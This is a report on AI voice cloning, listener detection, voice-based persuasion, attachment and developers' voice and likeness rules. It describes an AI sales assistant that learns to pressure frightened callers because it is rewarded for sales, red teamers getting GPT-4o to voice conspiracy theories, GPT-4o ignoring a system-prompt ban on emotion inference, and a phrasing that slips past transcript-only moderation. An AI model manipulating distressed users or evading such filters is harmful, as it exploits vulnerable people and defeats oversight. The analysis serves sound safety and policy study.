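Some people need a copy of their own voice because they have lost it. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, taking the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. It matters that Voice Engine needs only a short sample, because people rarely record hours of their speech in case they fall ill.

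People who have never been able to speak can benefit too. Livox, an app for people with disabilities, used Voice Engine to give them distinctive voices that stay the same across languages. *When voices can be cloned* describes research in which users of speech devices judged AI voices partly by whether they recognised themselves in them and whether the voices fitted their language and culture. A generic preset may therefore feel like someone else's voice even when it is clear.

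Dubbing is a commercial use with fewer complications, because the speaker usually commissions the translation and can easily consent. The company HeyGen used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice and accent, so a French speaker's English had a French accent.

Patients who can no longer speak may need voice cloning most, but they cannot read OpenAI's fixed consent sentence aloud, and an old video from school will not contain it. Requiring the sentence therefore excludes the kind of case OpenAI used to show the technology's value. OpenAI could make an exception for hospitals it has vetted, which could confirm a patient's identity and wishes with a signed form, for example. People with a degenerative illness could record the sentence while they can still speak.

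### Whether listeners can detect a clone

Voice cloning would be much less dangerous if people could easily hear that a voice was artificial. Barrington and colleagues tested this with ElevenLabs clones of their 220 speakers. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same" for all pairs of real recordings of one person and for 83.3% of pairs in which one clip was a clone.

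In a second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about clones of 40 voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from an online game that included 138 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems.

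| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices recognised as AI | Real voices recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

The two columns need to be read together, because a listener who calls every voice real would score 100% on real voices and 0% on clones. Lavan and colleagues used a standard measure that allows for this:

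d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices listeners call human, F is the share of clones they call human, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell the two apart. In the first test, H was 0.62 and F was 0.58, so d′ is about 0.31 − 0.20, or roughly 0.1, which means the listeners were close to guessing.

The way the clips were prepared may partly explain this result. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and the cloned recordings, and listeners in other experiments have reported using breathing and pauses as clues. The researchers also found that artificial voices that did not copy anyone were easier to detect than clones. Listeners called only 41% of these voices, generated with ElevenLabs, human, compared with 81% of the real voices in the same test.

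Listeners did better in Müller and Choong's game, but it included many older systems and revealed the right answer after each round. They recognised 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which a fraudster could easily buy. That is close to Barrington and colleagues' figure. With practice, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people 12 minutes of training with labelled human and AI voices. The participants' brain responses to the two kinds of voice began to differ, but their answers barely improved.

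More surprisingly, Müller and Choong found that players recognised a smaller share of real recordings than in a similar game in 2021. The share fell by 8.6 percentage points from 72.7%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of authentic speech. This is plausible, but the comparison is not exact, because the new game used different real recordings as well as different fakes, and players chose to take part. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech. If the trend is real, people recorded saying something embarrassing will find it easier to claim that the recording is fake.

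Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, whereas fraudsters often imitate someone the victim knows. The evidence on familiar voices is limited and mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 papers, five of which reported accuracies between 60% and 80%. In another of the 12, 102 participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. But *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* found that people rated clones of a friend's voice as no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. Friends may notice that something is slightly wrong without concluding that the voice is artificial.

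Gohsen and colleagues also tested 30 participants on cloned newsreaders to see whether distraction makes detection harder. A light memory task made no overall difference, and accuracy improved when participants watched related news footage while listening. With so few participants, the result mainly suggests that inattention does not fully explain people's mistakes.

In tests, software detects clones better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% of the time on one family of recent systems. Such detectors often fail on clones made by systems that were not covered in their training. According to Barrington and colleagues, most detection tools cannot check a call while it is happening.

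A watermark, a hidden signal in the audio, avoids some of this guesswork. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added one called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio, and anyone can check a file with OpenAI's public tool. A journalist with a suspicious recording could use the tool, but a mother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her son asking for bail money probably won't. Audio without OpenAI's watermark may also still be fake, because the caller may have used another company's software. During a live call, hanging up and ringing the son's usual number is more reliable than listening carefully.

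### Why a cloned voice deceives more easily than a copied style

Fifteen seconds of speech, or about 40 words, is enough to clone a voice but very little to learn someone's writing style from. Earlier language models also had difficulty imitating everyday writers.

People accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, but rarely a familiar writing style, so a written imitation usually needs other support, such as being sent from a stolen email account, before anyone acts on it.

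A cloned voice copies only the sound of a person's speech. If a man always calls his sister by a nickname, she may become suspicious when the clone uses her full name, so a careful fraudster would also imitate his choice of words. A developer's rules on impersonation should therefore cover the script as well as the voice. OpenAI can refuse to clone the man's voice, but the fraudster could still use ChatGPT to write convincing lines for a clone made elsewhere.

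### Pictures and video of real people

Image and video generators can imitate people's appearance in much the same way. A generator may have learned a celebrity's face from its training data, but a user can also upload a photograph of a private person and ask for a new picture of them. As with a voice sample, the developer cannot prevent this by removing the person from the training data.

Generated faces are at least as convincing as cloned voices. Barrington and colleagues cite experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Lavan and colleagues describe an effect called hyperrealism, in which people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. They found no such effect for voices overall. For video, people's accuracy was slightly better than chance on clips of people talking and at least 80% on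 fabricated political speeches. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which criminals stole $25 million with a fake video call.

Sexualised images of real people cause a different kind of harm, one that does not depend on deception. A fake nude of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if everyone who sees it knows that software made it, so a label or watermark does not solve the problem. A written sexual story about her would also be harmful, but a picture with her recognisable face is probably more humiliating and spreads more easily. A developer can reasonably refuse all sexual images of identifiable people, because it cannot reliably confirm that an adult in an uploaded photograph consented, and a child's consent would be irrelevant.

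### Voice and likeness law in the United States and the European Union

Much of the legal protection for voices in the United States comes from state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their identity. The case closest to the Sky dispute is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. A federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. Johansson could have relied on this precedent, but she would probably have had to show that OpenAI meant to imitate her. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects a person's voice and covers simulations of it.

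Other American rules restrict particular uses. In February 2024, the month after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. The rule exempts calls to people who have agreed to receive them. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

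In the European Union, rights over one's voice and image come largely from national laws, which vary. The General Data Protection Regulation adds some common protection by treating a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, so a company that clones a voice needs a legal basis such as consent. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images and video in a machine-readable way, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It does not require the permission of the person imitated. Disclosure would have made the fake Biden call less convincing, but it would not help someone shown in a sexualised image, who has to rely on other laws.

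Parody is the main reason not to require consent for every imitation. A comedian's impression of a president works because the audience recognises the voice and knows that the president is not speaking, and few presidents would approve a script that mocks them. The AI Act lets people who use deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic works disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work. But anyone can cut 20 seconds from a comedy programme and post them without the context. Although clips of human impressionists carry the same risk, cloning software can produce thousands of more accurate imitations. A general assistant that speaks only in preset voices cannot perform such parodies, but it can still write the sketch and let the user read the president's lines.

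## Manipulation through the sound of a voice

Suppose a telephone company uses an AI voice assistant to answer customers who want to cancel their contracts. The assistant offers everyone the same discount in the same words, but it could still influence callers through sound. It could speak warmly or urgently, and press harder when a caller sounds hesitant. The company could give it a voice that most people trust, or one that resembles the caller's own. After months of friendly conversation, a caller's attachment to the assistant could also influence their decision.

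A written discount also persuades some people, so a forceful delivery amplifies an influence that text already has. The same is true of a voice that sounds trustworthy to most listeners. Modelling the voice on the caller is specific to audio, because it uses information that a transcript does not contain. Pressing harder when the caller sounds hesitant is also specific to audio if the caller's words are neutral. If the caller says "I'm not sure I can afford this", a text model could exploit the hesitation too, so hearing it only amplifies the risk. People also become attached to text chatbots, so speech can at most amplify attachment.

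Persuasion isn't always manipulation. A warm voice that persuades someone to accept a good discount does no harm. The experiments below mostly measure how much a voice changes people's opinions or purchases, and the size of that change limits how much damage a manipulative company could do with the voice.

### Persuasive delivery

Damann, Knox and Lucas point out that academic studies of political campaigns often analyse only the transcripts of speeches, whereas journalists and campaign strategists frequently emphasise candidates' vocal style. Evidence from sales calls suggests that delivery matters. *Whispers in Your Mind* (2026) combined an experiment with data from more than 8,000 telephone sales calls in China. New customers were more likely to buy when the salesperson's voice was loud and bright (brightness is roughly the amount of high-frequency sound in a voice), while existing customers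 were more likely to buy again when the voice was loud but less bright.

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in five randomised field experiments with 123,946 calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. No voice was best for everyone, and the results varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the city and the day of the week. Plain statements also worked better than questions, a difference in wording that would appear in a transcript.

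OpenAI's red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI reports that they were concerned such claims might be more persuasive in speech than in text, especially if a user told the model to speak emotively.

### How persuasive GPT-4o was aloud

OpenAI measured GPT-4o's effect on hypothetical party preferences in a study of over 3,800 people. All lived in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid affecting a close election. Some participants listened to an audio clip and others held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the persuader. The AI clips had 78% of the human clips' effect on opinions, and the AI conversations had 65% of that of the human conversations.

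A week later, very little of the effect remained (0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips). OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite side only after this second survey, so those clips cannot explain the decline. However, OpenAI does not report how much of the human persuaders' effect remained after a week, so GPT-4o's influence may have faded no faster than theirs.

OpenAI classified GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and barely medium for text. The two studies measured different things, so the ratings don't show that the model was less persuasive aloud. The text study measured opinions on political topics, and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was in three of 12 comparisons.

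The voice study also doesn't show whether emotive speech makes a false claim more convincing, which was the red teamers' concern. To test this, OpenAI would have had to present the same words in a flat voice, in an emotive voice and in writing.

The results are weak evidence about current models. A voice model from 2024 was less persuasive than people under the conditions OpenAI tested, but later models may argue better, sound more natural or both. OpenAI published no persuasion study with GPT-Live in 2026. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in the framework OpenAI used to assess GPT-4o, but is not among the three it considered for GPT-Live.

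### Why text experiments may not predict speech

AI models have since become more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations between members of the public and either AI models or human persuaders. Elite competitive debaters shifted people's views on political issues by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers, who also had to type instead of using their voices.

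The AI models' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted the effect on opinions, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

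Speech would remove much of this advantage. At 160 words a minute, an assistant needs almost two minutes to say 294 words, and the listener can't skim them. The debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, including time spent thinking, and could easily speak faster. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, AI's lead over people should be smaller in speech than in text, unless its delivery makes up the difference. GPT-4o's results fit this prediction, although the two studies differ too much to confirm it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future research and cite work that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text.

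Few studies directly compare AI persuasion in speech and text. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested GPT-5 in both. GPT-5 changed the beliefs of 32 people in text and 24 people in audio significantly more than control conversations on unrelated topics did. But the study compared each group only with the control group, and groups this small could reveal only a large difference between text and audio.

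The audio version also used a cascaded pipeline, and participants could see the transcript during the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5's arguments still worked when people heard them, but not how much the voice contributed.

### A voice chosen for the listener

People judge speakers partly by their voices, even when better information is available. *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* reports that voters see candidates with lower-pitched voices as more competent and trustworthy, and it measures how large a policy difference must be to outweigh this preference. AI voices can benefit from similar impressions. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated generic AI voices as more trustworthy than human voices on average (57.9 versus 53.8) and considerably more dominant.

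A good first impression may not change anyone's mind, though. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked on the phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Every agent had the same prompt and a randomly assigned male or female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were, but agents with female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with stereotypes about women. A campaign could exploit this prejudice by choosing a male or female voice to suit each message.

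More generally, people may trust a voice more when it resembles their own. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun's team on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. On the television programme *Shark Tank*, entrepreneurs did better with investors whose timbre was similar to their own. In four experiments with advertisements, people also trusted similar voices more. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that the effect remained after her team controlled for gender and pitch, and that it matters most when listeners have little other information.

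Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, also found that people prefer voices like their own. Hyun's team found that Kickstarter campaigns raised more money when the speaker's voice was closer to the average, but Jaggy and colleagues found no increase in trust or liking for average voices. The Kickstarter result is observational, so something else about those campaigns may have attracted the money.

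*Digital Lyrebirds* reports experiments by Schanke, Burtch and Ray with a game in which players decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Participants trusted an AI partner significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. Hyun suspects that a close copy of a listener's voice could begin to seem creepy, particularly if people learned that companies were using one on purpose.

An end-to-end voice assistant receives a sample of the user's voice in every conversation, so the telephone company wouldn't need to obtain one elsewhere. Restricting a model to preset voices prevents it from copying callers, but not from using preset voices that resemble theirs. A company could create a range of voices from written descriptions, which OpenAI permits, and give each caller the voice closest to their own. Since none of the voices would imitate a real person, a rule against voice cloning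 would not apply.

### Replies adapted to audible emotion

An assistant that detects a shaky voice could slow down and ask whether the caller is all right. It could also conclude that this is a good moment to sell insurance. Detecting the emotion takes the same ability in both cases, but the assistants have different goals. If c is what the caller says, m the mood the system infers from the voice and a the system's reply, a sales assistant could choose the reply that maximises

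P(sale | c, m, a)

A system trained on recorded calls and rewarded for sales could learn tactics for frightened or lonely callers without the company programming them. It can exploit any quality of the voice that predicts who will give in, even if it misjudges the caller's mood, so the scientific doubts about inferring emotions offer little protection.

This risk has less evidence than the others. Jia and colleagues varied the chatbot's emotional tone but did not examine whether it suited the customer's mood. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 used more emotional appeals in conversations with people whose beliefs shifted a lot. In a separate analysis of 32 people, however, emotional appeals were not clearly related to how much beliefs changed. Both results concern the emotional content of GPT-5's words, not its response to a listener's voice.

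*Hear2Act* (2026) tests whether assistants adapt to prosody when they should. It contains 480 scenarios, each in two versions. One version states the relevant information about the speaker's situation in words, and the other conveys it only through delivery. Human annotators recovered the intended meaning from the synthetic delivery with 92% accuracy, so the delivery usually contained cues that a model could detect.

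A tester could use similar recordings to check for exploitation, playing the telephone company's assistant the same cancellation request in a confident, a hesitant and a tearful voice. The tester would then compare the discounts the assistant offers and how many times it asks the caller to reconsider. The assistant could speak more slowly to the tearful caller, but it should not make a worse offer or apply more pressure. This test applies the requirement of equal treatment across speakers to what the assistant tries to make the caller do. It would still allow most helpful adaptation, since an assistant can usually comfort callers without trying to sell them something.

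### Attachment through spoken conversation

During early tests of GPT-4o, some users spoke to the model in ways that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said that a human-like voice might increase such attachment and lead people to trust the model's mistakes. It also said that always letting users interrupt the model could affect how they treat other people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI that tested whether voice has such effects. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation: personal topics, non-personal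 topics or anything the participant liked.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for their initial scores and the time they spent with ChatGPT. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text |
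|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences favour voice and are statistically significant, but small. The largest is 0.11. If that is in points on the questionnaire's five-point scale, it is about 15% of the standard deviation of initial dependence scores.

The advantage disappeared among people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day. Among them, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and had more problematic use than those who used text. In all groups, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. But the researchers did not assign people's daily time, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT for longer.

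Adjusting for time spent could also make voice look less harmful than it is. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. If longer use causes dependence, an appealing voice does part of its harm by keeping people talking, and comparing people who spent equal time leaves that part out.

The trial's prompts for the voice versions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. According to an automated classifier, 47.4% of its messages were empathetic in text, compared with 42.7% in the engaging voice and 28.5% in the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking. The text version may therefore have encouraged dependence through its words, while the voices had a separate effect that the trial could not isolate. The trial also had no group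 without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a more human voice always creates more attachment. They are weaker evidence about people who talk to an assistant for an hour a day, since even the heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes.

Attachment could also make people easier to persuade. The Advertising Research Foundation summarises an experiment by Jeon, Lee and Yoon in which people chatted with a voice assistant and watched advertisements alongside it. Longer small talk made the assistant seem more human, increased people's intention to buy the advertised products and made them more open to the assistant's own recommendations. Small talk with a human companion had no such effect. The telephone company's assistant might therefore be more persuasive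 if it made small talk with callers before mentioning the discount.

### GPT-Live's scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI tested how GPT-Live responds when users seem to rely on it emotionally, giving safer answers higher scores. On prompts from real conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, a drop that OpenAI says was not statistically significant. On synthetic prompts, the score rose from 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1.

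The two models may still have differed in safety. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but if each answer either passed or failed and the two sets of answers were independent, a fall of this size would be statistically significant only with about 270 prompts or more. A smaller test could easily miss a real decline. OpenAI had also built the test around cases where the older model did not yet respond ideally, which should have made it easier for the new one to look better.

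OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts cover clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the real ones are more ambiguous and often come from longer conversations. Emotional reliance usually develops slowly, through ordinary remarks, so the real prompts are probably the better test of it. Both sets were meant to be difficult, and neither measures how often GPT-Live responds badly in everyday use.

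The tests also used sound differently. OpenAI turned the synthetic prompts into speech and played them to the model, but it transcribed the real recordings before generating responses, so the model apparently did not hear the users' voices. Neither test would therefore show how GPT-Live responds when a real user's tone conveys something the words don't, such as when someone sounds lonely while asking about the weather.

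### Erotic and violent speech

OpenAI restricts both erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o. Its concern that such content could be more harmful aloud than in writing is plausible, because a reader supplies the tone and pace of a written scene and can skip parts of it, while a listener hears a human-sounding voice perform every word.

To enforce the rule, OpenAI transcribed what the user said and ran its existing moderation model on the transcript. If the transcript contained a request for erotic or violent content, the system blocked the answer.

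A filter of this kind works well when the user asks for something explicit, but it checks only the words, not how they are spoken. A user could ask for a story about a massage and then say "slower, and closer to the microphone". Neither request is explicit, and the transcript of the story may be innocent too, but the performance might still be sexual. A scream of pain may not appear in the transcript at all. The filter can also wrongly block a calm summary of a murder trial because the request contains violent words.

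Judging how a model says something requires a classifier that processes its audio. OpenAI already had one to check whether GPT-4o was using the selected voice, but that task is easier because the classifier can compare the output with a sample of the right voice. An erotic tone has no equivalent sample, so developers would need people to label many recordings, and the labellers would disagree about some of them, such as a whispered bedtime story.

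GPT-Live did better than its predecessor on synthetic spoken prompts, scoring 0.97 on sexual content, up from 0.76, and 0.97 on gore, up from 0.61. OpenAI does not say whether the graders listened to the answers or judged only the words.

### Whether manipulation by voice needs its own rule

Salespeople, preachers and politicians used their voices to influence people long before AI, and a sceptic could argue that a general rule against manipulation is enough. Some evidence supports this. The best explanation for AI's persuasive advantage is the number of claims it makes, which has nothing to do with sound. At ordinary levels of use, people in the MIT and OpenAI trial became slightly more dependent on text than on voice. The European Union's AI Act also takes a general approach by banning certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, whether they use words or sounds.

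The sceptic is right that developers don't need a new principle. Frightening an elderly customer into keeping an expensive contract is wrong for the same reason whether the assistant speaks or writes. But a reviewer who applied the general rule to transcripts would find nothing wrong with the telephone company's calls, because every caller received the same offer in the same words. At a minimum, developers need to test the rule on recordings.

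Policies should also explicitly prohibit two practices, because the general rule leaves too much room for argument about them: modelling a voice on the listener's own to influence them without their knowledge, and changing an offer or adding pressure because a caller sounds distressed. A human salesperson can take advantage of a caller's distress but can't copy the listener's voice, and a useful product needs neither practice. The first prohibition would not affect patients who ask for a copy of their own voice so they can speak to others.

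The case for a separate rule on attachment is much weaker. A developer should discourage unhealthy dependence in both text and speech, and a rule that covered only voice would miss the text version of ChatGPT, on which participants became slightly more dependent than they did with voice.

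## How developers wrote and enforced separate policies

A company that decides its model should not name strangers or copy a listener's voice has to write that rule down and get the model or its customers to follow it. Where the company writes the rule affects who can change it, who has to follow it and whether outsiders can read it.

### Where a rule can sit

A rule against naming strangers from their voices could go in OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The Spec is public, and OpenAI trains its models towards it. But OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the October 2025 version that the models in its products do not yet fully match the document. A rule in the Spec therefore states how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and someone still has to test whether a particular model follows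 it.

OpenAI could instead put the rule in a system prompt, which it can change overnight without retraining the model. However, a system prompt covers only the product that uses it. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, but a business that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer platform writes its own. The model may also fail to follow the prompt. In He and colleagues' simulated law firm, GPT-4o inferred emotions in more than half of the clips even though the system prompt banned it.

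A usage policy binds customers instead of the model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid facial recognition databases that include people without their consent. They also forbid inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Such rules suit harms that depend on what happens after the model answers, such as a landlord rejecting a caller because of their accent. OpenAI similarly says it handles spam and scams mainly outside the model because they depend on how people use a text. However, the company has to notice the misuse before it can act.

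A developer can also leave a feature out of a product. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, so users could not point a camera at a stranger and ask it who the person was. But OpenAI kept its older voice modes available for people who wanted those features, and in those modes an older model's safeguards determine the answer.

OpenAI set out its rules on naming speakers and inferring their traits in the system card for GPT-4o, although system cards are meant to report tests, not set rules. The card is an awkward place for them because it describes one model at one time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. A user of GPT-Live cannot tell from the GPT-4o card whether its rules still apply.

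### Published rules at seven companies

The table lists some of the rules seven companies have published, with their dates. A company may cover an act in another document, so a gap in a row does not mean the company permits the act. Several of the documents are more than a year old and may have changed.

| Company | Document and date | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4V system card, September 2023 | Naming people from photographs, including celebrities |
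| OpenAI | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Naming speakers from their voices; ungrounded inferences; unhedged statements about traits such as accent |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, October 2025 | Speaking in any voice except the selected preset |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, October 2025 | Face databases without consent; misleading use of a person's likeness or voice without consent; emotion inference at work and in education |
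| Anthropic | System prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published August 2024 | Naming people from their faces, or confirming who they are |
| Microsoft | Limits on Azure face software, June 2022 | Face identification without Microsoft's approval; inference of emotion, age and gender |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024 | Use of biometrics without legally required consent; impersonation meant to deceive |
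| Meta | Acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Inferring people's identity, health or demographic details without a legal right to; impersonation without consent |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Violating a person's privacy or right of publicity |
| ElevenLabs | Conditions for voice cloning, 2025 | Cloning a voice without the right or consent to do so |

The clauses from Google, Meta and xAI are broad and address the customer. Whether xAI's clause forbids asking who is in a photograph depends on what counts as violating privacy, which differs between countries. But a broad clause also covers acts that nobody foresaw. Meta had a further reason to rely on one, because a licence was one of the few ways it could control the use of Llama, its family of open models. Anyone could download the weights and run them on their own computer, where Meta had no classifier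 to block an answer and where further training could undo the refusals.

Copying voices is a large part of ElevenLabs' business, so it cannot restrict customers to preset voices and relies on consent instead. For a quick clone, the user ticks a box to confirm that they have the right to use the voice, which would have done little to deter the magician who made the fake Biden call. A more detailed clone requires the speaker to read a text aloud.

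In its 2024 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude could describe a picture and ask the user who was in it. If the user named someone, Claude could discuss that person but was not to confirm that the picture showed them. This prevents a user from identifying someone by guessing names until Claude confirms one. It is also more helpful than a flat refusal, because someone sorting a family album can supply the names and get help with the captions.

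The words "as if" might lead Claude to claim that it can't recognise faces when it can, which is the same honesty problem as a voice model pretending to have only a transcript. The prompt is evidence of how Anthropic approached the problem in 2024, but that model has since had many successors, and the prompts for current versions of Claude may differ.

In June 2022, before the current generation of assistants, Microsoft announced that new customers would have to apply before using its Azure software to identify or match faces. It also withdrew the features that estimated a person's emotional state, gender and age from a photograph, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Its reasons for withdrawing the features included the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether such inferences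 hold across regions and groups. Barrett and colleagues had raised similar objections three years earlier.

Microsoft could withdraw age estimation because its software offered it as a separate function. A general model uses the same weights to describe a boy holding a kite and to estimate his age, so there is no separate function to switch off. Its developer has to restrict what the model answers, what input it accepts or who can use it.

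### The preset voice rule since February 2025

The February 2025 Model Spec included a rule headed "Always use the preset voice". In the October 2025 version, the rule covers any assistant that can generate synthetic speech, which must use only the voice that the user or developer selected. The assistant may change its tone, pace or vocabulary as far as a human speaker could.

The most important change since February 2025 is to the rule's rank. The Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. In February, the two highest levels, Platform and System, had equal authority. OpenAI says it renamed Platform to Root in September 2025 and placed it above System. OpenAI can override a System rule by sending the model a system message, but nobody can override a Root rule in a conversation.

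The October version puts the preset voice rule at the System level, so customers and users can't switch it off, but OpenAI could vary it for a particular product. By contrast, the rules on privacy and fairness are at the Root level. This ranking is sensible because the purpose of some products, such as one for patients who have lost their speech, would be to provide a voice outside the usual presets.

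The meaning of "preset" has also widened. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI released new speech models to developers in 2025, the models could use only OpenAI's own artificial voices. By December of that year, OpenAI was describing how its audio models performed with custom voices, and it now offers custom voices to approved customers. A business that has cloned its spokesman's voice with his consent can select the clone in advance, which arguably makes it a preset. The rule would then prevent the model from changing to another voice mid-conversation, while the consent procedure would determine which voices are available.

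OpenAI revised the Spec again in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. Its summaries of these revisions mention principles for teenagers, false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no change to the voice rule. The August summary also mentions a few small changes it doesn't list, so the rule probably remains, but its wording may have changed. If the new section's title is accurate, the section should discourage models that can detect a speaker from refusing with statements such as "I cannot detect the speaker".

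Taken literally, the October rule does not prevent the assistant from imitating real people. It permits voices that a human actor could perform, such as the "old lady voice" that the assistant uses at the user's request in one of the Spec's examples of good behaviour. A human impressionist can also imitate a president convincingly, and the rule's wording does not exclude such an impression by a preset voice. Protection against this has to come from elsewhere, such as the separate safeguards that OpenAI announced with GPT-Live.

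Allowing this variety also makes the rule harder to enforce automatically. A classifier that compares the model's output with the chosen preset must accept the preset voice playing an old lady but reject output that drifts into the user's voice. A strict classifier will cut off harmless performances, but one lenient enough to allow them may also let some imitations through.

### Other provisions on pictures, video and sound

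Some of the Spec's other provisions apply to harms from images and audio, although OpenAI wrote many of them in general terms. The privacy rule forbids the model from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. It allows the model to share information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The rule's examples concern a mayor's telephone number, estate agents and a company's employees, and none includes a photograph or recording.

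This rule could imply a ban on naming the stranger at the station, because where a private person was on a particular evening is private information. It applies less clearly to famous people. A senator's name is public, and saying that a photograph shows her is usually harmless, so the privacy rule seems to allow identifying her, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse.

The Spec's fairness rule has a similar gap. In its example, a model must give the same mark to the same mathematical proof whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The principle also applies to two job applicants who say the same words in different voices, but a developer who tested only the Spec's example would miss this harder case, where the transcripts are identical.

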